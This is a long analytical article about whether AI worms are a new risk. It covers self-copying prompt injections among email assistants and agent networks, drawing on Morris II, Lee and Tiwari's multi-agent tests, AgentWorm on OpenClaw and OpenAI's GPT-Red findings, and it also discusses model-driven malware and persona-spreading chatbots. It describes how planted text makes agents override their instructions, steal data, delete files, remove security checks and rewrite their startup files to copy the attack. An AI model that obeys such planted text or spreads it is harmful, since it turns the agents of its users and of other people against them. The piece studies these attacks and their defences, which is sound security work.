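# Are AI Worms a New Kind of Risk, or Prompt Injection and Social Engineering Again?

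## What is an AI worm, and what exactly is in dispute?

An AI worm is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next and depends on an artificial intelligence model to do so. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an early example, Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. People have since used the name for several different things, including a program that breaks into ordinary computers and a chatbot character that users share on internet forums. Some security specialists see old attacks under a new label, while others see a new kind of threat that existing defences do not cover. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

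### The basic terms

A worm is a program or text that copies itself from one host to another, so it spreads without further effort from its author. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that after the first victim, each further machine costs the attacker almost nothing, which makes worms attractive to attackers. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

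A worm's host is whatever carries it and passes it on. WannaCry's hosts were computers, such as an office machine that received a copy and then infected others on its network. An AI worm's host may also be an AI agent, a document or a person.

The payload is the content that an attack delivers, including any harmful instruction and the instruction to copy itself. In a malicious email it might be a passage of text that directs an AI assistant to leak personal data and to put the same passage into its next message. (Some writers keep "payload" for the harmful part alone.)

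A language model is a program that produces text in reply to the text it receives, called a prompt. An agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or running commands. An assistant that reads and answers its user's email is an agent.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them even though they didn't come from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an AI to research apartments, and text planted in one listing leads the AI to recommend that listing regardless of what the user wanted.

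Social engineering is getting a person to do what an attacker wants by deceit or persuasion, as when a phishing email poses as a bank and collects the reader's password. OpenAI classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering aimed at AI, and both attacks do work through language. But it is better to keep the term for attacks on people, because the difference between models and people matters for worms. A model that forwards a message has processed text in its input, while a person who forwards one has made a choice under somebody's influence, so what protects the model may do nothing to protect the person.

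### The Morris worm of 1988

The classic example of a worm is the program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on the evening of 2 November 1988. It infected Sun 3 and VAX computers running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it worked. On each computer, the program collected information about other machines it could reach. It then tried to enter them through a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, an unchecked input in a utility for looking up users, guessed passwords, and lists of machines whose logins needed no password. Once inside, it planted a 99-line starter program, which fetched the main program from the machine that had sent it. The new copy then repeated the process without human direction. *The Morris Worm*, a thirtieth-anniversary account, estimates that it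 infected 6,000 of roughly 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours. That figure is uncertain, since Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, found about 2,000 infected within fifteen hours. Some machines were infected so many times that they could do no other work. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere published fixes, and most computers were clear of the worm within 48 to 72 hours, according to *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989).

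### Four things that people call AI worms

Morris wrote every step of his worm's attack in advance. An AI worm relies on a model for part of the attack, and kinds of AI worm differ in which part.

A prompt worm is a prompt injection that makes a model copy the injection into its output, such as an email or a file, where another model may read it. The injection can be text or an image with text encoded in it. The host is the AI agent, together with whatever mailbox or document holds the text until the next agent reads it. Morris II is an example. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) reprints its designers' summary, which describes prompts that make a model repeat its input, do something malicious and deliver the input to new agents. The agent does all this with access that its owner gave it, so no one breaks into a computer in the ordinary sense.

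A model-driven worm is malware that uses a language model to choose and write its attack on each machine it reaches. Like the 1988 worm, it is a program that copies itself between computers, and its victims don't need to use AI. The model examines what the program has found on a target, proposes a way in, and tries something else if that fails. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, distinguish their worm, which uses the model to drive the attack, from a prompt worm, in which the model is mainly the environment or target of the spread.

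Such a program needs access to a model. If it calls a commercial service, the company that runs the service can refuse the requests or close the account. A weight-carrying worm is a model-driven worm that avoids this dependence by also installing a model's own files (the "weights", the numbers that training produces) on the machines it takes over. This requires an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run beyond the reach of its developer's controls. It also requires machines with graphics processors strong enough to run the model. In the Toronto design, infected machines with such processors carry the weights and run the model, while weaker machines carry only the worm's program and send their requests to the stronger ones.

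A self-spreading persona is a chatbot character that leads its users to post text that recreates it in other people's chats. The main account is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an internet forum essay by Adele Lopez, who went through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. She describes "seeds", short prompts that call up a certain type of mystical character, and "spores", longer records that let one particular character reappear. Lopez tried a few seeds and got such a character about half the time. The text gets copied, the model plays the character in conversation with the user, and the user, who posts the text, is the host. Lopez herself sees the model as a substrate for the persona. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, explores what her comparison with parasites would predict, while granting that the analogy has important gaps.

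It is debatable whether all four should be called worms. Spafford defined a worm as a program that can run independently, and a virus as code that attaches itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. By that standard a prompt worm is closer to a virus, because its text does nothing until a model reads it. There was a similar dispute in 1988, when the Berkeley students who raised the alarm reported an attack by "an internet virus", according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history of the event. Two MIT researchers, Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, later defended the word "virus". Spafford objected that their case treated the whole Internet as the infected host, whereas most computer professionals would have considered each machine a host. The persona also raises the question of what counts as the host. If it is the chat, the user is only the channel between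 two chats. But if it is the user, the infection happens through persuasion, and the persona looks much less like ordinary malware.

### How people talk past each other

Two publications use "AI worm" to mean different things. *What Is an AI Worm?*, an explainer from the security company SentinelOne, defines an AI worm by its self-replicating prompts, in contrast to the executable files that traditional viruses drop. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* uses the phrase for the Toronto program, which copies its own code onto each device it takes over. That program would not count as an AI worm by SentinelOne's definition, because it spreads no prompts from one AI assistant to another.

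Readers of the two articles could disagree about AI worms because they have different worms in mind. A reader of the first might say that AI worms are only prompt injection with a copying step. A reader of the second might object that the worm breaks into machines through weak passwords and unpatched software and works out its attack as it goes. Each would be right about the worm in the article they had read.

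### The claims on each side

Skeptics make three claims, and the most common is that AI worms are known attacks renamed. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Morris II "a natural extension of prompt injection" on his blog, though he added that it was neat to see it working. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys called such worms "no different in threat" from SQL injection in Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a box meant for ordinary text, such as a name, and the database carries them out. Bolster reasons that computers have always held data and instructions in overlapping spaces, so a machine could always mistake one for the other. An email that an AI assistant reads as an order is another example. Both men were commenting on a prompt worm, and their argument does not apply unchanged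 to a program that composes its own break-ins.

Skeptics also claim that AI worms need more automation than real systems allow. A prompt worm spreads only if an agent sends or saves its text without a person stopping it. The Morris II researchers partly concede this. In a passage quoted in Moonlock's *Zero-click worm can exploit ChatGPT, Gemini, and other AI tools*, they write that a human in the loop can prevent the spread when an email assistant only suggests replies. However, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between different agent systems in production use, through files the agents keep, with no click or other human action. How many real deployments give agents that much freedom is still in dispute. A related complaint about the Toronto worm is that the laboratory conditions were favorable to it, since every target had at least one exploitable flaw and the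 network had no antivirus software or active firewall.

Skeptics also say that no AI worm has spread in the wild, meaning on real systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. Morris II ran on the researchers' own virtual machines, and the Toronto worm ran on an isolated network. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, and that statement covered all prompt injection, not only the kind that copies itself. The personas complicate the skeptics' claim because Lopez found them on public forums. The dispute there is over whether what she saw was a worm.

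The main technical claim on the other side is that models can adapt the attack to each target. An older worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching the flaws they exploit is enough to interrupt its spread. Guan and colleagues call their worm a "fundamentally new" threat because it generates a strategy from what it finds on each machine. Patching one flaw may therefore leave it others to try.

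Those who see something new also claim that models can persuade people to pass the attack on. Lopez describes personas that convince their users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more personas. Her evidence is observational, drawn mostly from what people posted, and she says it is still unclear exactly what she was looking at. But if she is broadly right, a persona can work on one person over weeks of conversation, which a mass email cannot do.

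These claims often fail to meet. Someone can accept Schneier's remark about prompt worms and Guan's claim about model-driven ones without any contradiction.

### Four tests of a new category

"New" is as ambiguous as "worm". A software engineer who calls a risk new may mean that nobody knew of the flaw before, while a hospital's head of security may mean that last year's emergency plan no longer works. Four tests distinguish such meanings.

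1. Is the underlying weakness new? This concerns whatever the attack exploits, such as a programming error, a model's readiness to follow text it was only supposed to read, or a person's trust.
2. Is the way it spreads new? Here one looks at what moves, by which route, and who or what passes it on.
3. Do existing defences fail against it? The answer can be a matter of degree, since a patch, a filter or staff training may slow a worm that it cannot stop.
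4. Does it need planning of its own? That is, would an organisation already prepared for malware, prompt injection and phishing have to do anything further, such as write a separate response plan or make someone responsible for it?

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the Morris worm did. Its weaknesses were mostly familiar. Reynolds writes of "known access loopholes", and Spafford notes that experienced programmers already understood the danger of unchecked input. Its way of spreading was partly new. About a decade earlier, researchers at Xerox had built programs that travelled from machine to machine, but those did useful work and did not break in. Existing defences failed for a few days, until programmers wrote patches and administrators installed them. The worm plainly counted as new on the planning test, because it showed that nobody was in charge of coordinating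 a response across the network. DARPA, the US military's research agency, went on to fund a centre for that purpose at Carnegie Mellon University.

A weakness can also be new without needing a new defence. A routine update may fix a programming error that nobody has seen before, without a special plan. So Bolster's comparison with SQL injection, if it holds, settles only the test of weakness for prompt worms and leaves the other three open. Guan's point about patching is about defences, and it could be correct even if every flaw the Toronto worm used were decades old.

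## How does a prompt copy itself from one AI system to another?

A prompt worm spreads when an agent reads text from outside, obeys an instruction in it, and copies the text into something it sends or saves. Another agent reads that, and the loop repeats. Researchers have built such worms since 2024, first for email assistants and later for agents that run continuously on their owners' computers. Their experiments differ a good deal in how much of the loop they ran.

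### The four steps and what each one needs

Suppose Anna and Ben each let an AI assistant handle their email. An attacker sends Anna an email containing an instruction meant for her assistant. Four things have to happen before the worm infects Ben's assistant.

Anna's assistant has to read the message. It may do so because she asks for a summary or because it processes all incoming mail automatically. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to do anything, though the term is slightly misleading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still automatically index, retrieve and process the hostile text. An assistant that never processes mail from strangers therefore can't get the worm from one.

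For the prompt to spread, the assistant must then follow the instructions in the attacker's email. A language model receives its developer's standing instructions, Anna's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which instructions it should follow. Some models ignore planted instructions more often than others, and researchers can measure how often this step succeeds.

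To then copy the planted text, the assistant needs a tool for sending or saving that it can use without Anna's approval. It also has to copy the text accurately enough to preserve the instructions. If it summarizes the text as "the sender had some formatting requests", the next assistant has no instructions to follow.

Finally, Ben must have an assistant that reads his mail and is vulnerable to the same text. If Ben reads the message himself, he may see an odd paragraph and delete it.

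The text can also sit in a mailbox, a memory file or a list of scheduled tasks before it is read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* gives the required order as W ≺ R ≺ A, where ≺ means "comes before". An agent writes the attacker's text to a stored file (W), something later loads that file into a model's input (R), and the model then takes a risky action (A). The file does no harm until it is loaded. Reading hostile text tampers with whatever decides what the agent does next, whereas in computer security people usually associate tampering with writing and worry about reading mainly because it can expose secrets.

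A worm keeps growing only while its reproduction number, the average number of new hosts each infected host infects, is above one. For a prompt worm, this is roughly the number of other agents that read an infected agent's output, multiplied by the share of them that go on to complete the loop. If Anna's assistant writes to three people who have assistants, and one assistant in five catches the worm, the number is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. A laboratory success rate is therefore not enough to calculate the reproduction number. The calculation also requires knowing how many agents read each other's output, and most of the experiments assumed that figure.

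### Email assistants

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published the Morris II worm in March 2024 and later renamed it RAGworm. The new name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an assistant searches its stored messages for relevant ones and shows them to the model before the model drafts a reply. When an email containing the worm's instructions arrived, the assistant stored it automatically. The email had no effect until the assistant retrieved it while answering another message. The model then followed the instructions and added private details from the victim's mail to the reply, along with a copy of the instructions.

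*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the planted text contained the harmful task, an instruction to copy the text, and wording designed to make the model prioritize it. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an image version, in which the researchers encoded the instructions in a picture and the assistant forwarded it to further addresses. The picture could also serve as the spam or propaganda that the attacker wanted to distribute. The models were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA.

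The test used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to other vulnerable assistants for the worm to grow. That is plausible inside a company where everyone uses the same product, but much less so in ordinary email in 2024, when few recipients had an assistant that filed and answered their mail.

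The researchers built the assistants themselves and, as IBM notes, did not test any that were available to the public. The experiment therefore showed that a prompt could copy itself from one assistant to another in a system with the right properties, but not how many real systems had those properties.

### Chains and towns of agents

Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari studied this loop inside a single application in *Prompt Infection*. They simulated a team of agents in which only the first agent opened outside content (an email, a PDF or a web page), while the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. They tested whether an instruction in that content could reach the agents that never opened it.

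Lee and Tiwari's planted text told each agent to drop its original instructions, gave particular agents particular tasks, carried a shared note for collected data, and told each agent to pass the whole text on. In a healthy team, each agent performs its own function on what it receives, written as f₁ ∘ f₂ ∘ … ∘ f_N(x). In an infected team, agents such as the planner and editor stop doing their own jobs and all run the attacker's instruction, so the same function runs N times. Lee and Tiwari call this "recursive collapse". In most of their scenarios, the last agent left out the copying step, so the user might see a malicious link but not the text that had produced it.

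The main test paired each of 120 user requests with scams, malware links and manipulated content in turn, making 360 combinations. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari also ran a version of the attack that did not copy itself, and the comparison shows what copying adds.

The benefit of self-copying depended on how the agents communicated. When all the agents could see the full message history, the self-copying attack did better than the plain one by about 14% in relative terms with GPT-4o, and was roughly three times as effective with GPT-3.5. The small gain with GPT-4o makes sense, since text in a shared history reaches every agent anyway. When agents saw only part of what their predecessors had written, the self-copying attack became about 20% less successful, because the chain ended if a single agent failed to pass it on. The plain attack, however,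 rarely got past two agents in this setup.

Copying also made data theft less effective in some setups. To steal data, the attack had to take over at least three agents with different jobs: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out. When more than three agents shared a history, the attack that didn't copy itself did about 8% better on average than the one that did. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to reproduce the text made it harder for the agents to coordinate an already complicated task.

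Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o was better at recognising them. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5, which mostly garbled the text, did nothing, or produced an error. A weak model can therefore stop a prompt worm by failing to copy it correctly, while a more capable model that follows the planted text will copy it properly.

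Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 6.3 with 20, and their ratios imply about 11 turns with 50. They read this as a sign that the infection becomes more efficient in larger populations, but any infection that spreads through pairs would show the same pattern. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so a town five times as large needs only a few more turns.

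Memory decided the outcome in the town. Before speaking, each agent recalled three memories, which the system picked by how recent, relevant and important they were. A model scored their importance. When the planted text manipulated that score, it stayed among the recalled memories and the infection took over. Without the manipulation, agents still received the text but stopped recalling it, and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

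The town experiment has two limitations. Lee and Tiwari infected the agents by overriding their basic instructions, which is a stronger intervention than hiding text in an email. And, as in the other experiment, the agents all belonged to one simulated system, so the text never had to pass from one owner's assistant to another's.

### Agents that keep running

By the end of 2025, researchers were finding parts of the loop in commercial products. The security company Radware reported a flaw, which it named ZombieAgent, in ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, hidden instructions in an email could take data, save themselves to ChatGPT's memory, or use the inbox to spread further. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025. Another demonstration, AgentHopper, targeted AI coding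 assistants. Its text was stored in git repositories, where programmers keep and share their code, and spread through them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks built on prompt injection, classifies only three as AI worms, but two of them completed five stages of an attack, more than any attack in the other categories.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *AgentWorm*, a study whose first version called the worm ClawWorm. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers to run an AI agent. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, edit files and take part in group chats on dozens of messaging services. It also keeps its standing instructions in plain text files that it loads every time it starts.

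AgentWorm differs from Morris II in its use of those files. An infected agent persuades another to add the worm's text to its startup instructions, and the second agent then treats the text as its own instructions. It carries out the harmful task every time it starts and offers the text to whoever it meets in the chat. The study includes a log in which an infected agent, Alice, welcomes a newcomer called Bob and recommends some setup steps, which Bob adopts. When Carol joins, Bob welcomes her in the same way, just under two minutes after Alice's message and without anyone directing him to.

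Zhang and colleagues tested three routes, in which the infected agent shared a link to a web page containing the instructions, recommended an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or sent the text directly in the chat. They combined each route with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if the text entered the startup file, the task ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on in response to an ordinary message. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials.

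The overall figure hides large differences. Add-ons worked in 82% of trials, direct messages in 55% and web links in 51%. Models differed even more, and persistence on the attacker's side made a difference with all of them:

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
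| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Each attempt could last up to eight conversational turns, in which the infected agent answered questions and gave further reasons. The study's phrase "initiated by a single message" accurately describes how an infection starts, but many victims were infected only after some persuasion.

Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the text into its startup file and refused to run the harmful command, but still passed the text on. It spread the text more often (55%) than it ran the command (48%). Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who looked only for damage would miss them.

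In each of 90 further trials, the worm's text was still in the startup file after five restarts, and no agent removed it on its own.

The researchers let the worm spread for up to five hops, each from an infected agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with add-ons, 4.1 with web links and 3.0 with direct messages. Links and add-ons point to a stored copy, so each new victim receives exactly the same text. In a direct message, the model writes the text out again, and the wording changes. A command from a "coordinator" turned into a suggestion from a peer, and precise directions became vague. The success rate per hop was 96% for add-ons and 74% for direct messages. If the hops are independent, the probability of five successes in a row is about 82% for add-ons and 22% for direct messages. Rewording is a weakness of worms made only of words, but it also makes them harder to catch with a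 filter that looks for an exact string.

It is less clear how much of this would carry over to real deployments. The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw software with its default settings, which is much more realistic than Morris II's purpose-built assistants. But every copy ran on a single physical machine, and a relay program stood in for the messaging services. The researchers scripted the first infection and had put the malicious add-ons in place beforehand, so the high figure for add-ons may reflect how readily agents follow setup instructions more than how readily they install something. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The hop tests seem to have used the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, which complied most often.

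Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak across 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle of interaction and that owners clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle. Multiplying five contacts by a success rate of 84% gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for Minimax-M2.5, and the same calculation gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. In their model, cleaned agents can catch the worm again, so the outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance cleaning. The share of agents infected at that point is

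1 − c/b, where b = ln(1 + k × s) and c = −ln(1 − γ).

In this formula, k is the number of contacts, s is the success rate and γ is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, b is about 1.10 and c about 0.05, so roughly 95% of agents end up infected. If owners clean half of the infected agents in every cycle, 37% still end up infected.

Those alarming numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Under the formula, the worm survives whenever k × s is greater than γ/(1 − γ), which is about 0.053 when owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. With five contacts per cycle, a success rate of just over 1% would be enough. The outbreak would therefore last even if the model resisted the worm 98 times out of 100, because each infected agent stays infected for about twenty cycles and meets five others in each. The researchers carefully measured the success rate, s, but they did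 not measure the number of contacts, k, or the cleaning rate, γ. They also assumed that every agent runs the same model and can be infected in the same way, although in their own tests OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely.

### From one product to another

A worm that infects only one product can't spread to computers running something else, a limit the original Morris worm also faced. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm's text to a second agent program, Hermes Agent, and got comparable infection rates. This shows that the weakness isn't unique to OpenClaw, though the test didn't show one copy of the worm passing from an OpenClaw agent to a Hermes agent.

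In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, published two months after the first version of AgentWorm, Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang claim to have made that kind of crossing. They worked with three open-source agent programs, which they call A, B and C. They first built a tool that searches a program's source code to find stored files whose contents reach the model. It found 31, of which 26 fed into the user's side of the conversation and five into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The models obeyed planted text more readily when it arrived on the user's side, apparently because they took it for a direct request rather than background.

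The most useful files for the worm were those that hold an agent's scheduled tasks. The program reads these files at intervals and feeds their text to the model again, without any further message from the attacker. If the agent then posts to a shared channel, other makes of agent may read the post, save their own version and continue the cycle of copying. Because drift had weakened AgentWorm's direct messages, Zha and Wang used a set of models to search for wording that still works after summarising and paraphrasing.

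Reported attacks have spread across different programs in chains of three hops, without being adapted to each program. In some cases an agent with few permissions passed instructions to one that was allowed to run code, and the attack also took data from agents' workspaces. If these results hold up, they counter the objection that prompt worms work only where every agent is the same.

The evidence is thinner than AgentWorm's, though. Zha and Wang responsibly withhold the names of the programs and the text of the attack while the developers work on repairs. However, they report the models' compliance only as "High" for one position and "Lower" for the other, and leave the detailed measurements to a later version. Readers can't tell whether the three-hop chain worked once in fifty attempts or nine times in ten, which would be much more worrying. For now, the study is better evidence that the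 crossing is possible than that it is easy.

### OpenAI's finding, and whether it was new

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, found these injections. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red works toward a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI uses the attacks to train its models to resist them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June 2026.

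In the experiments that OpenAI described, GPT-Red-style attackers also had to plant text that would make the model repeat it where others could see it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest example, in which a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session for Thursday afternoon. Text hidden in the email led the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, including the hidden text. If the recipient's own assistant read the reply, it could do the same.

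The other examples did more damage. In one, a user asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from a set of data. A fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, a false note led an agent to remove a security check from a script that builds software. A longer attack, on the workplace chat service Slack, led the agent through a series of messages that each seemed relevant, until it pursued the attacker's aims and reposted the planted text. OpenAI calls this attack "multi-hop", but each hop was a message read by the same agent, whereas each hop in AgentWorm was a different agent.

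The email and file attacks worked on an internal version of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5, both fairly recent models. None of the attacks had any effect outside simulated tools, and Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents doing so. OpenAI demonstrated the reading, obeying and copying steps, but what the next reader would do has to be inferred. The email example is also less remarkable than it sounds, because ordinary email programs quote the original message under a reply by default. With those programs, the hidden text would have gone out with the reply even if the assistant had ignored it.

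OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new, according to Cross, but earlier work makes that claim hard to support. Morris II used self-replicating prompts two and a half years earlier, with ChatGPT among its targets. IBM reported at the time that OpenAI had acknowledged the vulnerability and was working on resistance to it. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari ran their whole study on OpenAI's models and showed text passing through chains of agents, which OpenAI's examples did not show. ZombieAgent's spreading method used a flaw in ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI had fixed nine months before the post. PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Morris II as a case study of prompt self-replication.

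The attack itself had been described about two and a half years before OpenAI's post, but OpenAI's method of finding such attacks and its use of them in training can fairly be called new. Earlier researchers mostly wrote their attacks by hand, while OpenAI had a model search for them. The model found several that worked, some of them phrased like routine office requests. Zha and Wang had automated part of that search in May, but OpenAI applied it to its own recent models before release. The company now includes self-copying among the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and it expects later models to resist such text better as a result.

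### How far each worm got

The studies used "worm" and "self-replicating" for quite different amounts of spread. In the table, a hop means the text passed from one agent to another and took effect there.

| Work | Setting | Spread shown | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | Email assistants built for the test | At least one hop, for about one generated message in five in one configuration | No public email assistant tested |
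| Lee and Tiwari | Simulated agent teams and a town of up to 50 agents | Several hops | All agents inside one simulated system |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unmodified OpenClaw | Up to five hops within one product; separate infections of a second product | One physical machine, simulated chat channels |
| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Three unnamed agent programs | Three hops across products | Few success rates given |
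| ZombieAgent, as TechRadar reports it | ChatGPT connected to email | Spreading through the inbox, without a count of hops | OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025 |
| OpenAI's post (2026), as Cross reports it | Simulated email, files and Slack | One copy by one agent | No second agent |

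## Is a self-replicating prompt anything more than prompt injection?

Every prompt worm begins with a prompt injection, and each further infection needs another one. Skeptics conclude that the worm is simply a prompt injection with an extra instruction. They are right about the cause, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the worm is, since some of the fastest worms in history also used familiar flaws.

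### The argument that it is only injection

Schneier on Security called Morris II an extension of prompt injection without giving an argument, but there is a simple one. A prompt worm can't infect an assistant that never follows instructions in its incoming mail, however cleverly the worm's copying instruction is worded. If an assistant does follow such instructions, an attacker can get it to leak a file, delete a folder or repeat a paragraph. All three work because the model acts on an instruction its user never gave, so a worm doesn't need a second weakness to copy itself.

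The same reasoning applies to the whole outbreak, because the worm infects the tenth assistant in the same way as the first. If developers fixed prompt injection completely, they would therefore stop prompt worms too, without needing a separate defense. Attackers could still steal data from mailboxes one at a time if developers blocked only the copying.

One recent taxonomy of prompt injection, *SoK* (2026), fits this view. It sorts attacks by technique, such as overriding earlier instructions, giving the model a persona or encoding the text. It treats self-replication as part of an attack's lifecycle, which its categories don't cover, rather than as a type of injection.

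In Dark Reading, Andrew Bolster compared the problem to SQL injection, while OpenAI compared it to social engineering, such as phishing. Both comparisons make it sound familiar, but the first is much more reassuring, because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection and nobody has a comparable fix for phishing. Companies instead filter mail, train staff, limit what any one employee can do, and assume that somebody will eventually click. OpenAI's own protections look much more like these defences against phishing. It trains models to ignore planted instructions, monitors for attacks, isolates some tools and asks users to confirm important actions.

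### Why SQL injection is a poor comparison

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". But in December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned against the comparison.

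His argument depends on how programmers fixed SQL injection. The standard solution, a parameterised query, sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

That repair works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model doesn't make this distinction, because it only uses its input to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can mark a passage as data, or train the model to give it less authority, but the model may still follow instructions in it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special access that someone with less access misuses. He considers language models "inherently confusable", unlike ordinary confused deputies, which programmers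 can repair.

Even if he is right, a worm can't start without an injection. But nobody yet knows how to make a model immune to injection, so developers can instead limit what a successful one achieves. One rule he recommends, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Anna's assistant could not search her mailbox or send mail in her name while it was reading a stranger's email, so Morris II would have had nothing to steal and no way to spread. But the assistant could also no longer answer strangers by itself, which may be much of the reason Anna wanted one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* found the same trade-off in its review of defences, where every measure that prevented an attack, rather than just making it less likely, also made the application significantly less useful.

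Bolster suggested splitting one large model into separate services with checks on what passes between them, though he didn't claim that the fix would be easy. The protection would have to come from the checks, since planted text passed readily between agents in the simulated teams that Lee and Tiwari tested.

The NCSC's argument answers Bolster. It doesn't answer Schneier, because it applies to all prompt injection, whether or not the text copies itself. A prompt worm could exploit a weakness that is unusually hard to fix and still be nothing more than prompt injection.

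### Does the model have to be tricked?

A more radical reply is that a prompt might spread among agents without anyone tricking them. Ars Technica made this argument in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other. An agent might repost a prompt because it seems useful, or because posting tips is the agent's job. A perfect defence against injection would not stop such reposting, so the first premise of the skeptics' argument would be false.

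*The Promptware Kill Chain* offers some support for this, pointing out that getting text in front of a model may be enough if the text requests something the model would do anyway. Repeating text is a very ordinary request. Kimi-K2.5 often passed on AgentWorm's text while refusing the harmful command in it, but the text also included an instruction to copy it, so this was still injection.

"Willing" may also be the wrong word for agents on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the network, reports that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners give their agents more latitude than others. An agent that shares every tip it reads may be doing what its owner told it to. The study also found that people had got around the site's checks for agents and posted spam and hidden prompts in bulk, so a prompt that seems popular with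 agents may have been spread by a person.

Two publications describe attacks through Moltbook posts that use ordinary prompt injection and don't depend on an agent choosing to share the text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains how a single injection could cascade through the network because one bot's output becomes another's input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes some agents acting directly on a planted post, while others receive instructions to pass the attack to agents they are connected to.

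Lee and Tiwari's experiment comes closest to testing whether agents share text willingly, and its results are evidence against it. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, planted text without a copying instruction rarely got past two agents. But these agents had jobs such as planning and editing, and no particular reason to share anything. A better test would release the same useful-looking text on a network like Moltbook, with and without an instruction to copy it, and compare agents whose owners encouraged sharing with agents whose owners did not.

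Agents may share a prompt willingly, but it does no harm until somebody acts on it, even if thousands of agents repost it. If an agent follows the prompt against its owner's wishes, that is prompt injection again. Willing sharing could therefore explain how some prompts spread, but not how they take over the agents that read them.

### Promptware

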